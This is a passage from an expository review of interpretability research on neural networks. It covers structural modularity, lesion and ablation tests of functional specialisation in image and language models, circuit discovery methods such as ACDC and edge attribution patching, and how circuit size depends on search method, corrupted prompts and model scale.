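A few comparisons across sizes come close to this. Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B both have 24 layers of 16 heads, and Pythia-2.8B and Pythia-6.9B both have 32 layers of 32 heads. The head graphs within each pair therefore have the same nodes and possible edges. The larger model in each pair has a wider residual stream, which lowers the edge scores expected by chance, so the scores need correcting for this. The larger model is also only about 2.5 to 3.5 times the size of the smaller one, and the larger models have too few training runs to rule out chance.

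For models with different layouts, the most reasonable comparison is the gap between Q and its average over matched shuffles. The shuffles have to preserve the layers and each node's total, as in a fair test of GPT-2's communities. The comparison should also be repeated with the same number of groups and with the same average number of neighbours. If the gap widens with size under all of these choices, and by more than it varies between training runs, that is reasonable evidence that structural modularity increases with size within that family of models.

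Researchers could check the method by planting groups of known strength in networks of every size, as Filan and colleagues did at one size. If equally strong planted groups get different gaps at different sizes, the gaps in trained models have to be corrected for that difference. A trend in raw Q, z-scores or the number of modules across the Pythia family wouldn't be good evidence of whether modularity changes with size.

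## Whether clusters do separate jobs

A clustering score describes only connections, even when corrected for size. Two groups of neurons can have no connections between them and still do identical work, like the two halves of the invented fruit network. To find out whether groups do different jobs, researchers disable them one at a time and record what the network can no longer do.

### Lesion tests

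Hod and colleagues ran this test on image classifiers, borrowing the word "lesion" from studies of brain damage. They divided each network by spectral clustering, with 16 clusters for networks trained on small images and 32 for those trained on ImageNet. They then cut each cluster into pieces that lie within a single layer, because different layers tend to represent different things. To test a piece, they set every weight into and out of its neurons to zero and took two measurements:

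- importance: the drop in accuracy over all test images
- class spread: the largest drop for any class of image minus the smallest

A cluster that only recognised ships would have a high class spread, because without it accuracy on ships would fall sharply while accuracy on cats stayed the same. For comparison, the team repeated both measurements on 19 random groups with the same number of neurons from the same layer.

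Their effect size is the average, over all the pieces in a network, of

*2x / (x + μ)*

Here *x* is the measurement for a piece and *μ* is the average for its random groups. The score lies between 0 and 2, and 1 means no difference. If disabling a piece lowers accuracy by 6 points and disabling a random group lowers it by 4 on average, the piece's score is 12 / 10, or 1.2.

They also ranked each piece among its random groups and converted the rank to a number *p* between 0 and 1, where a low *p* means the piece outranks most of its groups. The Fisher statistic is the average of −log *p*, and chance alone would give 0.98. A few exceptional pieces can raise it a lot. If half the pieces ranked above all 19 of their random groups and the other half ranked below all 19, the statistic would be about 1.86, even though the pieces would be no more important than random groups on the whole.

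These are the results for clusters that the team found from the weights of the whole network:

| Network | Importance, Fisher statistic | Importance, effect size | Class spread, effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, MNIST | 2.13 | 1.12 | 0.70 |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 1.29 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.21 | 0.79 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

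Every network had more pieces of high importance than chance would produce. But in three of the five, the typical piece mattered less than a random group of neurons of the same size. In the CIFAR-10 network, an effect size of 0.68 means that removing a typical piece lowered accuracy only about half as much as removing a random group. Perhaps clustering gathers many of the little-used neurons together, leaving some pieces with almost no important neurons.

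The class-spread results count more strongly against specialisation. Hod and colleagues tried four ways of clustering each network, and the effect size for class spread was below 1 with all four. In the CIFAR-10 network, the low spread is partly expected because removing the pieces did little damage overall. This can't explain the result for VGG-16, where removing the pieces did more damage than removing random groups, but the damage was spread more evenly over the classes.

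Clusters might also divide the work by feature instead of by class. For example, one might detect fur, which helps with many animals. To test for this, the team used optimisation to create an image that excited all the neurons in a piece as strongly as possible. If the neurons respond to related features, one image should excite them all. In the two VGG networks trained on ImageNet, the pieces scored between 1.04 and 1.10 on this measure, a small but consistent advantage over random groups. In the CIFAR-10 network, the pieces scored 1.33 to 1.38 when the clusters came from correlated activations, but that result is partly circular, because neurons with correlated activations should be easy to excite together. With clusters from the weights, the same network scored 0.87 or 1.01.

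Some clusters in these networks are unusually important, and the neurons within a cluster may respond to related features, but the clusters don't specialise in different classes. We also can't tell from these results whether specialisation changes with network size. VGG-16 and ResNet-18 were trained on the same images, yet their effect sizes for importance fall on opposite sides of 1.

### How separate the connections have to be

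Ordinary networks have such entangled clusters that a weak link between structure and function may not be surprising. Béna and Goodman's pairs of modules show what happens when researchers control the separation directly. Their first study of this kind, *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021), used modules of 100 neurons, each of which saw one digit. Because no single definition of specialisation seemed satisfactory, they measured it in three ways:

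- **Bottleneck retraining.** Each module sends its output through five neurons. After training the pair on the main task, they froze everything except the weights that read those five neurons, and retrained these weights to name one of the two digits. A specialised module should do well on its own digit and badly on its partner's. The bottleneck is necessary because a readout from all 100 neurons could learn to name the digits even if the module's weights were random.
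- **Weight masks.** They searched for the 5 per cent of the network's weights that could best name a given digit with all the others set to zero. They then counted how many of the chosen weights were in each module.
- **Correlation.** They kept one digit the same, varied the other, and checked how much a module's activity changed. A specialised module's activity should hardly change when only its partner's digit does.

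For each measure *M*, they computed

*(M_own − M_other) / (M_own + M_other)*

A module that identified its own digit correctly 90 per cent of the time and its partner's digit 30 per cent would score (0.9 − 0.3) / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.5. A fully specialised module scores 1, and a module equally accurate on both digits scores 0.

Measured by bottleneck retraining or correlation, specialisation began to rise only when Q exceeded 0.49, out of a maximum of 0.5. At that point, fewer than 100 of the 10,000 possible connections in each direction remained, or fewer than one per neuron. Measured by the weight masks, specialisation rose gradually from the start but wasn't substantial until Q was about 0.4, so a network with a Q of 0.35 could have almost none.

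Training gave the modules no reason to keep the digits apart, because nothing penalised them for exchanging more information than the task required.

Trained networks are much less separated than this. At a Q of 0.49, about 1 per cent of a module's connections lead to the other module. In the perceptrons that Filan and colleagues clustered in 2020, at least 40 per cent of a typical group's connection weight led out of it. The exact threshold surely depends on the task, the number of modules and the strength of the connections, so we can't apply 0.49 to a language model. But these networks show that moderately separate connections don't always mean separate jobs.

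### Training networks to have clusters

If ordinary training leaves clusters too entangled to specialise, a researcher could add a reward for separating them. Golechha and colleagues did this by training networks to minimise

*usual error − λC*

where *C* is the share of a matrix's squared weight that lies inside the clusters, and *λ* sets the strength of the reward. They chose the clusters before training, simply by cutting each layer into four blocks of neighbouring neurons. Starting from clusters that an algorithm had found made no lasting difference, so the network evidently adapts to whatever division it is given. A one-layer transformer could learn modular addition (addition that wraps around, like hours on a clock) perfectly with every component fully clustered.

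They then tested for specialisation in two ways. In an OFF test, they disabled only one cluster to see whether it was necessary for a task. In an ON test, they disabled every cluster except one to see whether that cluster was sufficient by itself.

On CIFAR-10, clusters favoured particular classes in networks trained with the reward and in networks trained without it. In one network trained with the reward, a cluster could recognise trucks on its own, and the network could hardly recognise them when that cluster was removed. Any block of neurons is likely to matter more for some classes than for others, so a pattern like this in one network is weak evidence of specialisation without a comparison.

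The language models showed even less division of labour. The team fine-tuned Gemma, a small open model from Google, on chemistry questions in several categories. The clusters hardly specialised by category, with or without the reward, and the model trained with the reward performed worse than the one trained without it. In the clustered version of GPT-2, for 80 per cent of the text samples, no single cluster in the layer they tested could predict the right answer. Most of the other samples could be predicted by only one or two of the four clusters, while in the ordinary model, samples that a single cluster could predict could often be predicted by three or four. This might be a mild form of specialisation, but it could also mean that each cluster had become less capable alone.

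The reward did make circuits smaller. On CIFAR-10, the circuit for recognising a class had on average 61 per cent more parameters in an ordinary network than in a clustered one. Removing the connections between clusters doesn't directly explain this, because there were only 1,024 of them in a network with about 271,000 parameters. The training must have reorganised the circuits in some other way. The team measured circuits only in image classifiers, because the search needed too much computation for larger models. A network can therefore become simpler to analyse, because each behaviour uses less of it, even if its clusters don't do different jobs.

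Earlier versions of the paper framed the result differently, so citations should specify the version. Golechha and colleagues suggest that their measure may work at the wrong level of detail, because it looks at one weight matrix at a time and uses categories they chose in advance. A cluster might have a coherent job that doesn't correspond to trucks or to a category of chemistry question.

### Early work on language models

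Another approach is to find the neurons that matter for a task and then check whether they occur together. One of the first studies to do this for transformers was *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). It covers two older Google models, T5 and the mixture-of-experts model Switch Transformer. The team wrote 576 yes-or-no tests, of which 529 were about the meanings of ambiguous words, 39 about facts and 8 about standard language tasks. For each test, they measured how well each neuron's activation predicted the right answer and picked the top 1 per cent of neurons in every layer.

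T5 has no built-in experts, so they sorted its MLP neurons into groups using correlations among them, without changing what the model computes. They then counted the groups that contained far more of the top neurons than chance would put there:

| Kind of test | Such groups in T5 | With neurons grouped at random |
|---|---|---|
| Word meanings | 33.8% | 25.2% |
| Facts | 21.4% | 6.1% |
| Language tasks | 12.0% | 0.7% |

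Random groups score well on word meanings because many of the tests share top neurons. If a few neurons do well on hundreds of tests, whichever group contains them will score well too. The results for language tasks are more convincing.

The team also added noise to the groups in T5's last four layers that best predicted the answers to four language tasks. Disturbing a tenth of the groups in those layers, or about 3 per cent of all groups in the model, reduced average accuracy by nearly 30 per cent, to the level of guessing. Above a certain amount of disturbance, targeting whole groups lowered accuracy more than targeting the same number of neurons chosen individually. This suggests that the neurons in a group probably work together.

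However, the same noise also badly hurt performance on five tasks that the team hadn't used to choose the groups. The disturbed groups may therefore serve language tasks in general, in which case the experiment shows that they are important but not that different groups handle different tasks. The difference was much smaller in Switch Transformer, where the team fine-tuned the model after restricting its choice of experts. Average accuracy was 74.5 per cent with only the task-related experts and 72.8 per cent with only the others. Fine-tuning probably allowed the remaining experts to take over much of the work of the excluded ones.

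In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) looked for specialisation among whole weight matrices in three Llama-family models with about 7 billion parameters each. They had ChatGPT list the skills required by questions from 174 multiple-choice datasets. They also pruned each model once per dataset and recorded how much of every matrix remained. They linked two matrices strongly if the datasets that depended on them required the same skills, then used the Louvain algorithm to divide the matrices into communities.

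The communities had clearly different mixtures of skills. This is a weak result, because similar skills linked the matrices in the first place. A separate graph of the skills did not reproduce standard categories from cognitive science, such as memory and social cognition.

Their more informative test was to fine-tune only the matrices in one community on datasets that matched its skills. This changed the weights more than fine-tuning an equal number of random matrices did, but it brought no clear gain in accuracy. Fine-tuning every matrix worked best. These results are only moderate evidence against specialisation. We might expect a specialised community to be the best place to improve its skills, but the best place to add new knowledge to a model need not be where it uses old knowledge. A whole weight matrix is also a very coarse unit, which can hide specialisation, as it did in Li and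 Subramani's ablations.

### Four kinds of task in six large models

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, a preprint by Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), provides the strongest evidence for specialisation in large language models, at the level of single neurons. They studied six instruction-tuned models from four families, with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They assembled 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. They chose these domains because each corresponds to a different network in the human brain, although many of the individual tasks have not been tested on people in a brain scanner.

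Each task consists of pairs of prompts that differ slightly and have different answers. For example, "The keys on the table" calls for "are", while "The key on the table" calls for "is". The team scored every MLP neuron by attribution patching, a fast approximation to ablating neurons one at a time:

*score = (activation on the original prompt − activation on the alternative) × gradient*

The gradient measures how much a small change in the neuron's activation would shift the model towards the original answer. If a neuron has an activation of 2 after "keys" and 0.5 after "key", and the gradient is 0.1, its score is (2 − 0.5) × 0.1 = 0.15. A neuron scores zero if it responds to the plural but has no influence on the verb, or if it influences the verb but has the same activation on both prompts.

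For each task, the team kept the top 0.1 per cent of neurons, or 1,311 to 2,523 depending on the model. They defined the overlap of two tasks as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. The average overlap was 12.9 per cent for pairs of tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent for pairs in different domains. When they clustered the tasks by overlap alone, the groups matched the four domains well, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78.

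In a model with 2 million MLP neurons, each task has a set of 2,000 top neurons. At these percentages, two tasks in the same domain would share about 460 of them, two tasks in different domains about 120, and two random sets about two. So even tasks in the same domain have mostly different top neurons, and tasks in different domains still share far more than expected by chance. Part of that overlap may arise because the important neurons for all four domains are concentrated in the same middle and late layers.

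To test the neurons' effects directly, the team ablated the top neurons for one task while the model worked on another, replacing each activation with its value on the alternative prompt. Accuracy fell by 25.9 per cent on average when the two tasks were from the same domain and by 2.5 per cent when they weren't.

| Domain of the ablated neurons | Tasks in the domain | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
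|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Formal reasoning has the most tasks, so it accounts for about two-thirds of the within-domain pairs and dominates the overall average. If all four domains counted equally, the average loss within a domain would be about 19 per cent, still much larger than the loss between domains. The pattern held in each of the six models. The kinds of error also matched the domain of the ablated neurons. Models with ablated language neurons made grammatical mistakes but mostly reasoned correctly, while models with ablated physical-reasoning neurons drew wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences.

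Some of the similarity within domains may come from how the team built the tasks. Several arithmetic tasks pose the same kind of problem in digits and in words, and seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template with two worked examples. Han and colleagues found that similar vocabulary couldn't account for all of the overlap. They also ran the analysis on GPT-2, which can represent the meanings of the words but did no better than chance on the reasoning tasks. Its neurons separated language from everything else but didn't separate the three kinds of reasoning, so the finer division seems to depend on being able to do the tasks. GPT-2 is both much smaller and older than the other models, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

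### When the division forms

Han and colleagues suggest that separate neurons keep computations from interfering with one another. If the same neurons served both arithmetic and social reasoning, training that improved one could damage the other. If so, the division should develop as a model learns. *Pre-carved Niches* (Li and Li, 2026), another preprint, tests this by following a Pythia-410M model from its first training step, using 14 language, physical and social tasks.

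Li and Li found some of the pattern before training had begun. They concentrated on three tasks in which the model has to choose a singular or plural noun after a word such as "that" or "those". One uses regular nouns, one uses irregular nouns, and one puts an adjective before the noun. With random weights, the regular and irregular tasks already shared 15 per cent of their top neurons, while each shared only about 3 per cent with the adjective task. (They kept the top 1 per cent of neurons and divided by the size of one set, so these figures aren't comparable with those of Han and colleagues.)

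A network with random weights has no skills to divide, so this overlap must come from the prompts and the architecture. In the first two tasks, "that" or "those" comes immediately before the answer, where the method measures activations, so the network processes nearly the same contrast in both. In the third, an adjective separates that word from the answer. This is probably part of the explanation, but inserting a random word instead of an adjective didn't have the same effect, and Li and Li don't settle on a cause. Whatever the cause, overlap scores need to be compared with those from an untrained copy of the model. The ablations by Han and colleagues are better evidence than their overlaps because ablation can only reduce a model's accuracy if the model has learned something.

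During training, the overlap between the regular and irregular tasks stayed roughly flat, then jumped by 7 percentage points at step 19 and by 15 points at step 80, reaching between 53 and 61 per cent. A second run had similar jumps at slightly different steps. Eighty steps is about 170 million tokens, less than a thousandth of Pythia's normal training. Zhang and colleagues found a much slower process in T5, where groups of neurons took about 15 per cent of training to settle into a stable ranking and single neurons took about 75 per cent. But Zhang and colleagues followed many functions over a whole training run, while Li and Li followed two nearly identical tasks at the very start of training.

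Many neurons kept changing even when the overlap was high. In one run, 165 neurons were in the shared set at both step 24 and step 80, while 1,124 entered and left it at least three times. The physical tasks, which the model was hardly learning, showed no lasting division. Li and Li conclude that interference can't be the origin of the pattern, because part of the pattern appears before learning, but that interference could still contribute later. They report that official Pythia checkpoints show a division for physical tasks at 2.8 billion parameters but not at 1.4 billion. They predict a size threshold but haven't yet tested for one. They studied two runs of one model and one family of grammatical tasks, which isn't enough to establish when the four domains separate in a large model.

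### Selective damage and self-contained modules

If ablating one set of neurons ruins arithmetic and spares grammar, and ablating another does the reverse, the model doesn't necessarily have a separate module for each task. The two tasks could still share almost all their neurons. Suppose both use the same 900 neurons, and each also has 50 of its own that turn the result into an answer. Ablating either set of 50 would damage only one task.

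Attribution patching could easily miss those 900. A neuron that responds to any addition problem is equally active for "86 + 15" and "86 + 16", so it scores zero even if the model can't add without it. Replacing its activation with the value from the other prompt would also have no effect. Han and colleagues got similar results when they replaced activations with zeros or averages, but they still chose the neurons by comparing pairs of prompts. They also scored only MLP neurons, and only at the last position before the answer, so the analysis excluded any attention heads that the domains share. They found the same pattern when they repeated the analysis with sets ranging from the top 0.05 per cent to the top 5 per cent of neurons. This makes the extreme case less likely, but neurons that score zero would be missing from all the sets.

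The ablations rule out the opposite extreme, in which every kind of task depends on the same critical neurons. This establishes functional specialisation but not structural modularity. Han and colleagues grouped neurons by the tasks they affect, and it is still an open question whether the neurons for one domain also connect more strongly to one another. The closest thing to a link between the two properties in a language model is still a single community of heads for a single skill, copying, which Wang found from GPT-2's weights.

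The ablations by Han and colleagues are all OFF tests, but a claim about self-contained modules needs an ON test. Researchers would have to keep the neurons for arithmetic, replace the activity of everything else, and see whether the model could still add. It almost certainly couldn't with only 0.1 per cent of its MLP neurons, because those neurons depend on earlier layers and attention heads for their input. It would be more useful to restore other components until the model can add again, and count how many it needed.

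## Circuit size as a measure of complexity

To find a circuit, researchers keep a small set of a model's connections, corrupt all the others, and check whether the model can still do the task. The circuit's size is a rough measure of how complicated the model's method is.

In computer science, the circuit complexity of a function is the number of gates in the smallest logic circuit that computes it. For example, four AND, OR and NOT gates are enough to tell whether exactly one of two inputs is true. Circuit complexity depends only on the function, whereas circuit size in a neural network depends on the particular trained model and set of prompts, so two models that always give the same answers can have circuits of very different sizes.

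### Indirect object identification

The standard example is a small language task in GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. The sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. One way to get the answer is to list the names, discard the one that appears twice and output the other. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how the model does this. (This is a different Wang from the one who clustered GPT-2's heads.)

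They scored the model by its logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A logit is the raw score a model gives each possible next token before it turns the scores into probabilities. The logit difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 prompts, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model preferred the right name 99.3 per cent of the time.

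Each prompt also needs a corrupted version that keeps the form of the sentence but removes the clue. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, replaced the second "John" with a third name, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, Sally gave a drink to". Nothing now favours Mary over John, so the logit difference is close to zero. Elimadi (2026), in the preprint *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, swapped the two names instead, which makes John the right answer and should make the logit difference negative.

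### The edges of GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small has 156 nodes, made up of 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks. The residual stream connects each node to everything after it, with three edges to each later head (for its query, key and value) and one to each later MLP block. If the token embeddings count as a starting point and the final output as an end point, 31,320 edges lead into heads, 1,014 into MLP blocks and 157 into the output, for a total of 32,491.

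A researcher has to measure how much each of these edges matters for the task, because they have no strengths of their own, unlike the edges in a clustering graph.

### Scoring edges by patching

To patch an edge, a researcher runs the model on the clean prompt but gives the receiving component the sender's output from the corrupted prompt. The other components still receive the sender's current output. If the logit difference hardly changes, the edge probably doesn't matter for the task.

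Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned this into an algorithm called ACDC:

1. Start with the whole graph and sort the nodes from output to input.
2. Take the first node and patch one of its incoming edges.
3. Measure how far the model's predictions are from those of the intact model. The measure is the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.
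4. If patching the edge raised the divergence by less than a threshold, τ, remove the edge for good. Otherwise, restore it.
5. Repeat for the node's other incoming edges, and then for the next node.

In the Greater-Than task, GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. When tested on this task, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

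Besides τ, the outcome depends on the order in which ACDC tests edges and on the replacement values. Suppose two edges carry the same information and the model needs only one of them. Removing the first does no harm, but the second then becomes essential, so the order of testing determines which one stays. Conmy and colleagues found that order affected the result in one of their experiments. On two tiny transformers built to run known programs, ACDC performed poorly when the replacement values were activations from corrupted inputs but recovered the circuits perfectly when they were zeros.

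### Scoring edges by gradients

ACDC has to run the model at least once for every edge, which is slow for large models. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of every edge from two forward passes and one backward pass:

*score = (z′ − z) · ∂L/∂v*

Here *z* is the sender's output on the clean prompt and *z′* is its output on the corrupted one. The last term is the gradient of the loss *L* with respect to the receiver's input *v*. The loss is the negative logit difference. Han and colleagues applied the same idea to neurons.

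The estimate can fail badly when an effect levels off. Suppose the logit difference rises by 1 as the signal on an edge goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. The signal is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching the edge would lower the logit difference by 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero.

Hanna and colleagues fixed this with EAP-IG, where IG stands for integrated gradients. It averages the gradient over *m* steps between the corrupted prompt and the clean one:

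*score = (z′ − z) · (1/m) Σ_k ∂L/∂v, measured k/m of the way to the clean prompt*

They used five steps. In the example, these would put the signal at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The logit difference has a slope of 1 at the first two points and 0 at the rest, so the average is 0.4 and the score is 0.8, much closer to the true effect of 1. (In practice, the method blends the embeddings of the two prompts, and the signals on the edges follow.)

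The simplest way to build a circuit from these scores is to rank the edges by absolute score and keep the top *k*. Using absolute scores keeps edges that reduce support for the correct answer. Wang and colleagues found attention heads in GPT-2 that have this effect, and a circuit without them could outperform the full model while misrepresenting how the model works. Hanna and colleagues used a greedy search instead of ranking because it gave more faithful circuits.

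Some of the chosen edges may serve no purpose. Keeping a head's output is pointless if every input to that head is corrupted, so Hanna and colleagues removed such edges. On a subject–verb agreement task, this removed every edge from EAP's 100- and 200-edge circuits and left only 807 edges in its 1,000-edge circuit.

### From faithfulness to size

The next step is to run the model with the top *k* edges intact and all the others corrupted. Faithfulness is the share of the model's performance that survives:

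*F(k) = (circuit score − corrupted score) / (clean score − corrupted score)*

It is 0 if the circuit does no better than the fully corrupted model and 1 if it matches the intact one. Here is an invented example with a clean score of 3.5 and a corrupted score of 0:

| Edges kept (*k*) | Circuit's logit difference | *F(k)* |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 250 | 1.75 | 0.50 |
| 500 | 2.80 | 0.80 |
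| 1,000 | 3.15 | 0.90 |
| 32,491 | 3.50 | 1.00 |

Circuit size is the smallest number of edges tested, *k*, that reaches a target. With a target of 85 per cent, the size here is 1,000 edges, about 3 per cent of the total, although any number from 501 to 1,000 might have been enough. Elimadi found the same size at that target for a copy of GPT-2 small given some further training on web text. A stricter target can require many more edges.

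The corrupted twin affects the result because its score appears twice in the formula. If a circuit has a logit difference of 2.8 and the clean score is 3.5, its faithfulness is 0.8 when the corrupted score is 0, but 0.9 when the corrupted score is −3.5. The choice of twin also changes the signals on all the corrupted edges, which changes the circuit's own score. Sizes measured with different twins are therefore not comparable.

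A circuit's size also means little without a measure of its faithfulness. The preprint *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports EAP circuits, each with 5 per cent of GPT-2's edges, for seven variants of the name task. Their faithfulness scores ranged from −0.85 to 0.40 on the kind of prompt used to find them. A negative score means the circuit did worse than the fully corrupted model.

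### Count and fraction

In the Pythia circuits described at the start, the share of edges fell with model size while the number of edges probably rose. Counting edges in the same way for three sizes of GPT-2 shows how far the two measures can drift apart:

| Model | Layers × heads per layer | Edges | Share taken up by 1,000 edges | Edges in 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 × 12 | 32,491 | 3.1% | 325 |
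| GPT-2 Medium | 24 × 16 | 231,877 | 0.43% | 2,319 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 × 25 | 2,235,025 | 0.045% | 22,350 |

GPT-2 XL has about 12 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small and 69 times as many edges. If both models used the same 1,000-edge circuit, the circuit's share of the model's edges would be 69 times smaller in GPT-2 XL, without any change in method. Hanna and colleagues aimed for circuits with 1 to 2 per cent of the edges, which is a few hundred edges in GPT-2 small but up to 45,000 in GPT-2 XL.

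The number of components in a circuit is a better guide to whether a task takes more machinery in a larger model than the fraction of the model they make up. The fraction is useful for estimating how much of the model can be ignored when studying the task.

The measured size of a circuit depends on what counts as a part. Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 heads for the name task, which is 18 per cent of GPT-2 small's heads. They describe it as 1.1 per cent of the model because they counted each head at each position in the sentence as a separate node, and most heads in the circuit matter at only one or two positions. They also left the MLP blocks out of the circuit, although the model can't do the task if all the blocks after the first are disabled.

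Even a count of heads can exaggerate how complicated a method is. The 26 heads fall into only seven classes. Three of the heads, the "name movers", do nearly the same job of finding the remaining name and copying it to the output. If a larger model split this job among ten heads, its circuit would be larger even though the method was the same.

### The smallest circuit found

Nobody can check every possible circuit in GPT-2 small, because there are 2^32,491 sets of edges. A published circuit size is therefore an upper limit on the size of the smallest working circuit, and a smaller one might exist.

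Better searches find smaller circuits. In *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used equations instead of patching to separate the part of each activation that comes from a chosen source. On the name task, Greater-Than and a task about completing code documentation, their circuits matched the full model's performance with fewer nodes than circuits from ACDC or EAP. In the preprint *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026), the circuit found by a direct search for the cause of a model's refusals needed 21,605 edges to reach 86.5 per cent faithfulness. Searching separately before and after layer 15 gave a circuit with comparable faithfulness and about half as many edges.

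A weak search may also fail to reach the target. When Hanna and colleagues scored edges on the name task by logit difference, the faithfulness of both EAP and EAP-IG circuits levelled off at about 0.6, while circuits based on real patching quickly passed 0.8. Elimadi did reach 0.85 with EAP-IG, but used a different corrupted twin and a further-trained model. Researchers are still trying new searches. *MechRL* (2026), another preprint, trains a reinforcement learning agent to remove edges one by one.

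In a comparison across model sizes, a search method that estimates the effects of edges less accurately in large models would find larger circuits there, even if the smallest working circuits hadn't grown. A researcher can check for this by repeating the comparison with a second method.

### Small circuits that are hard to understand

A circuit with three per cent of GPT-2 small's edges has about 1,000 arrows when drawn, too many for a readable diagram. *EAP-GP* (2025), which proposes another gradient-based search, found that its typical circuits had too many edges to fit in a reasonably sized figure. It shows diagrams only for the Greater-Than task, with 99.9 per cent of the edges removed.

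Every node is also complicated internally. A single MLP block in GPT-2 small contains 3,072 neurons, and each edge carries a list of 768 numbers. Finding the edges shows where information flows, but not what that information is. Wang and colleagues needed separate experiments to work out what each class of heads does, including "backup" heads that take over only when the usual ones are disabled.

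A faithful circuit may also leave out important parts. Like the neuron scores that Han and colleagues used, patching with a corrupted twin misses any part that works the same way on both prompts. Patching with averages over a broad range of text usually reveals more of these parts, and so tends to produce larger circuits. A circuit found with corrupted twins may therefore look smaller only because of the patching method.

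Circuit size also does not show whether a circuit is specific to its task. Hanna and colleagues found a large circuit for naming categories (diamonds are gems). It had a faithfulness of 0.61 when they tested it on naming the country of a capital city, while the circuit for capitals had a faithfulness of only 0.2 on categories. They think the category circuit works on more tasks partly because it is so big.

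### Weight-sparse transformers

Ordinary training does not encourage small circuits. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, an OpenAI study, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models with very few connections, using a design similar to GPT-2 and a dataset of Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They tightened this limit gradually, usually over the first half of training, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. They also kept only about one in four activations.

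They then measured circuits for 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a string. These circuits use much finer units than heads and blocks. A node is one neuron, one channel of an attention head, or one place where a component reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is a single non-zero weight. Edge counts from these models therefore can't be compared with the thousands of edges in a GPT-2 circuit.

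The search also differs in that each node has an on-off switch, and an optimiser adjusts the switches to keep both the task error and the number of active nodes low. A node that is off stays at its average value over the training text. The target was usually a task loss of 0.15, roughly the loss from giving the right answer a probability of 86 per cent every time. Choosing nodes by gradient scores instead gave much larger circuits at every target loss, which is further evidence that circuit size depends on the search method.

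The sparse and dense models had equal loss on general Python code, but the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller, whatever the target. Disabling a circuit badly damaged performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

The gap may partly come from how Gao and colleagues counted edges. Their search removes nodes, and every non-zero weight between the remaining nodes counts as an edge. In a dense model, ten channels that feed ten neurons have 100 edges, even if most of the weights are negligible. Removing edges directly might shrink the dense circuits more than the sparse ones. They say pruning edges would be ideal, but they pruned nodes because it was simpler to compute.

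Some of the sparse circuits are small enough to understand completely. The one for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another registers whether it is single or double. An attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string. In another circuit, the model measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a "bracket" signal over the text. The team correctly predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes. Very long lists also caused mistakes in dense models of similar ability.

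Gao and colleagues call circuit size "only a proxy" for interpretability, and they spent about a day of a researcher's time on each of the three circuits they studied by hand. They also acknowledge that their circuits fail causal scrubbing, a stricter test that requires a circuit to keep working when the excluded nodes take any value they have on ordinary text, not just their average. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), a follow-up study, cites a critique that raises the same doubt, titled *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*.

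The team also tested how model size affects the trade-off between capability, measured by loss on general Python code, and average circuit size. In a model of fixed total size, removing more weights shrank the circuits but raised the loss. Widening the model improved the trade-off. With the same number of non-zero weights, wider models had both lower loss and smaller circuits, because the connections were spread over more neurons and each neuron had fewer of them.

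This doesn't show that ordinary models develop smaller circuits as they grow. A sparse model's total size includes weights that are zero, so a wide sparse model can have as few working connections as a narrow one, whereas a larger ordinary model has more connections as well as more neurons. Even among the sparse models, greater capability didn't always bring smaller circuits, since longer training lowered their loss but generally made their circuits larger.

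No one can yet train a large model this way either. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and the team struggled to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

### Description length

Circuit size applies to one task at a time, but the complexity of a whole network can be measured by its description length, which is the number of bits needed to specify the network well enough to preserve its performance. A network that still works after its weights are crudely rounded contains less information than its parameter count suggests.

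Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in the preprint *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, start from a two-part code. To send a large body of text, the sender first transmits a model and then the text, encoded with the help of that model's predictions. A more precise model makes the second part shorter but the first part longer. With the best compromise, the extra cost compared with knowing the true source of the text is roughly

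*λ log n*

where *n* is the number of samples in the text and *λ* is the learning coefficient.

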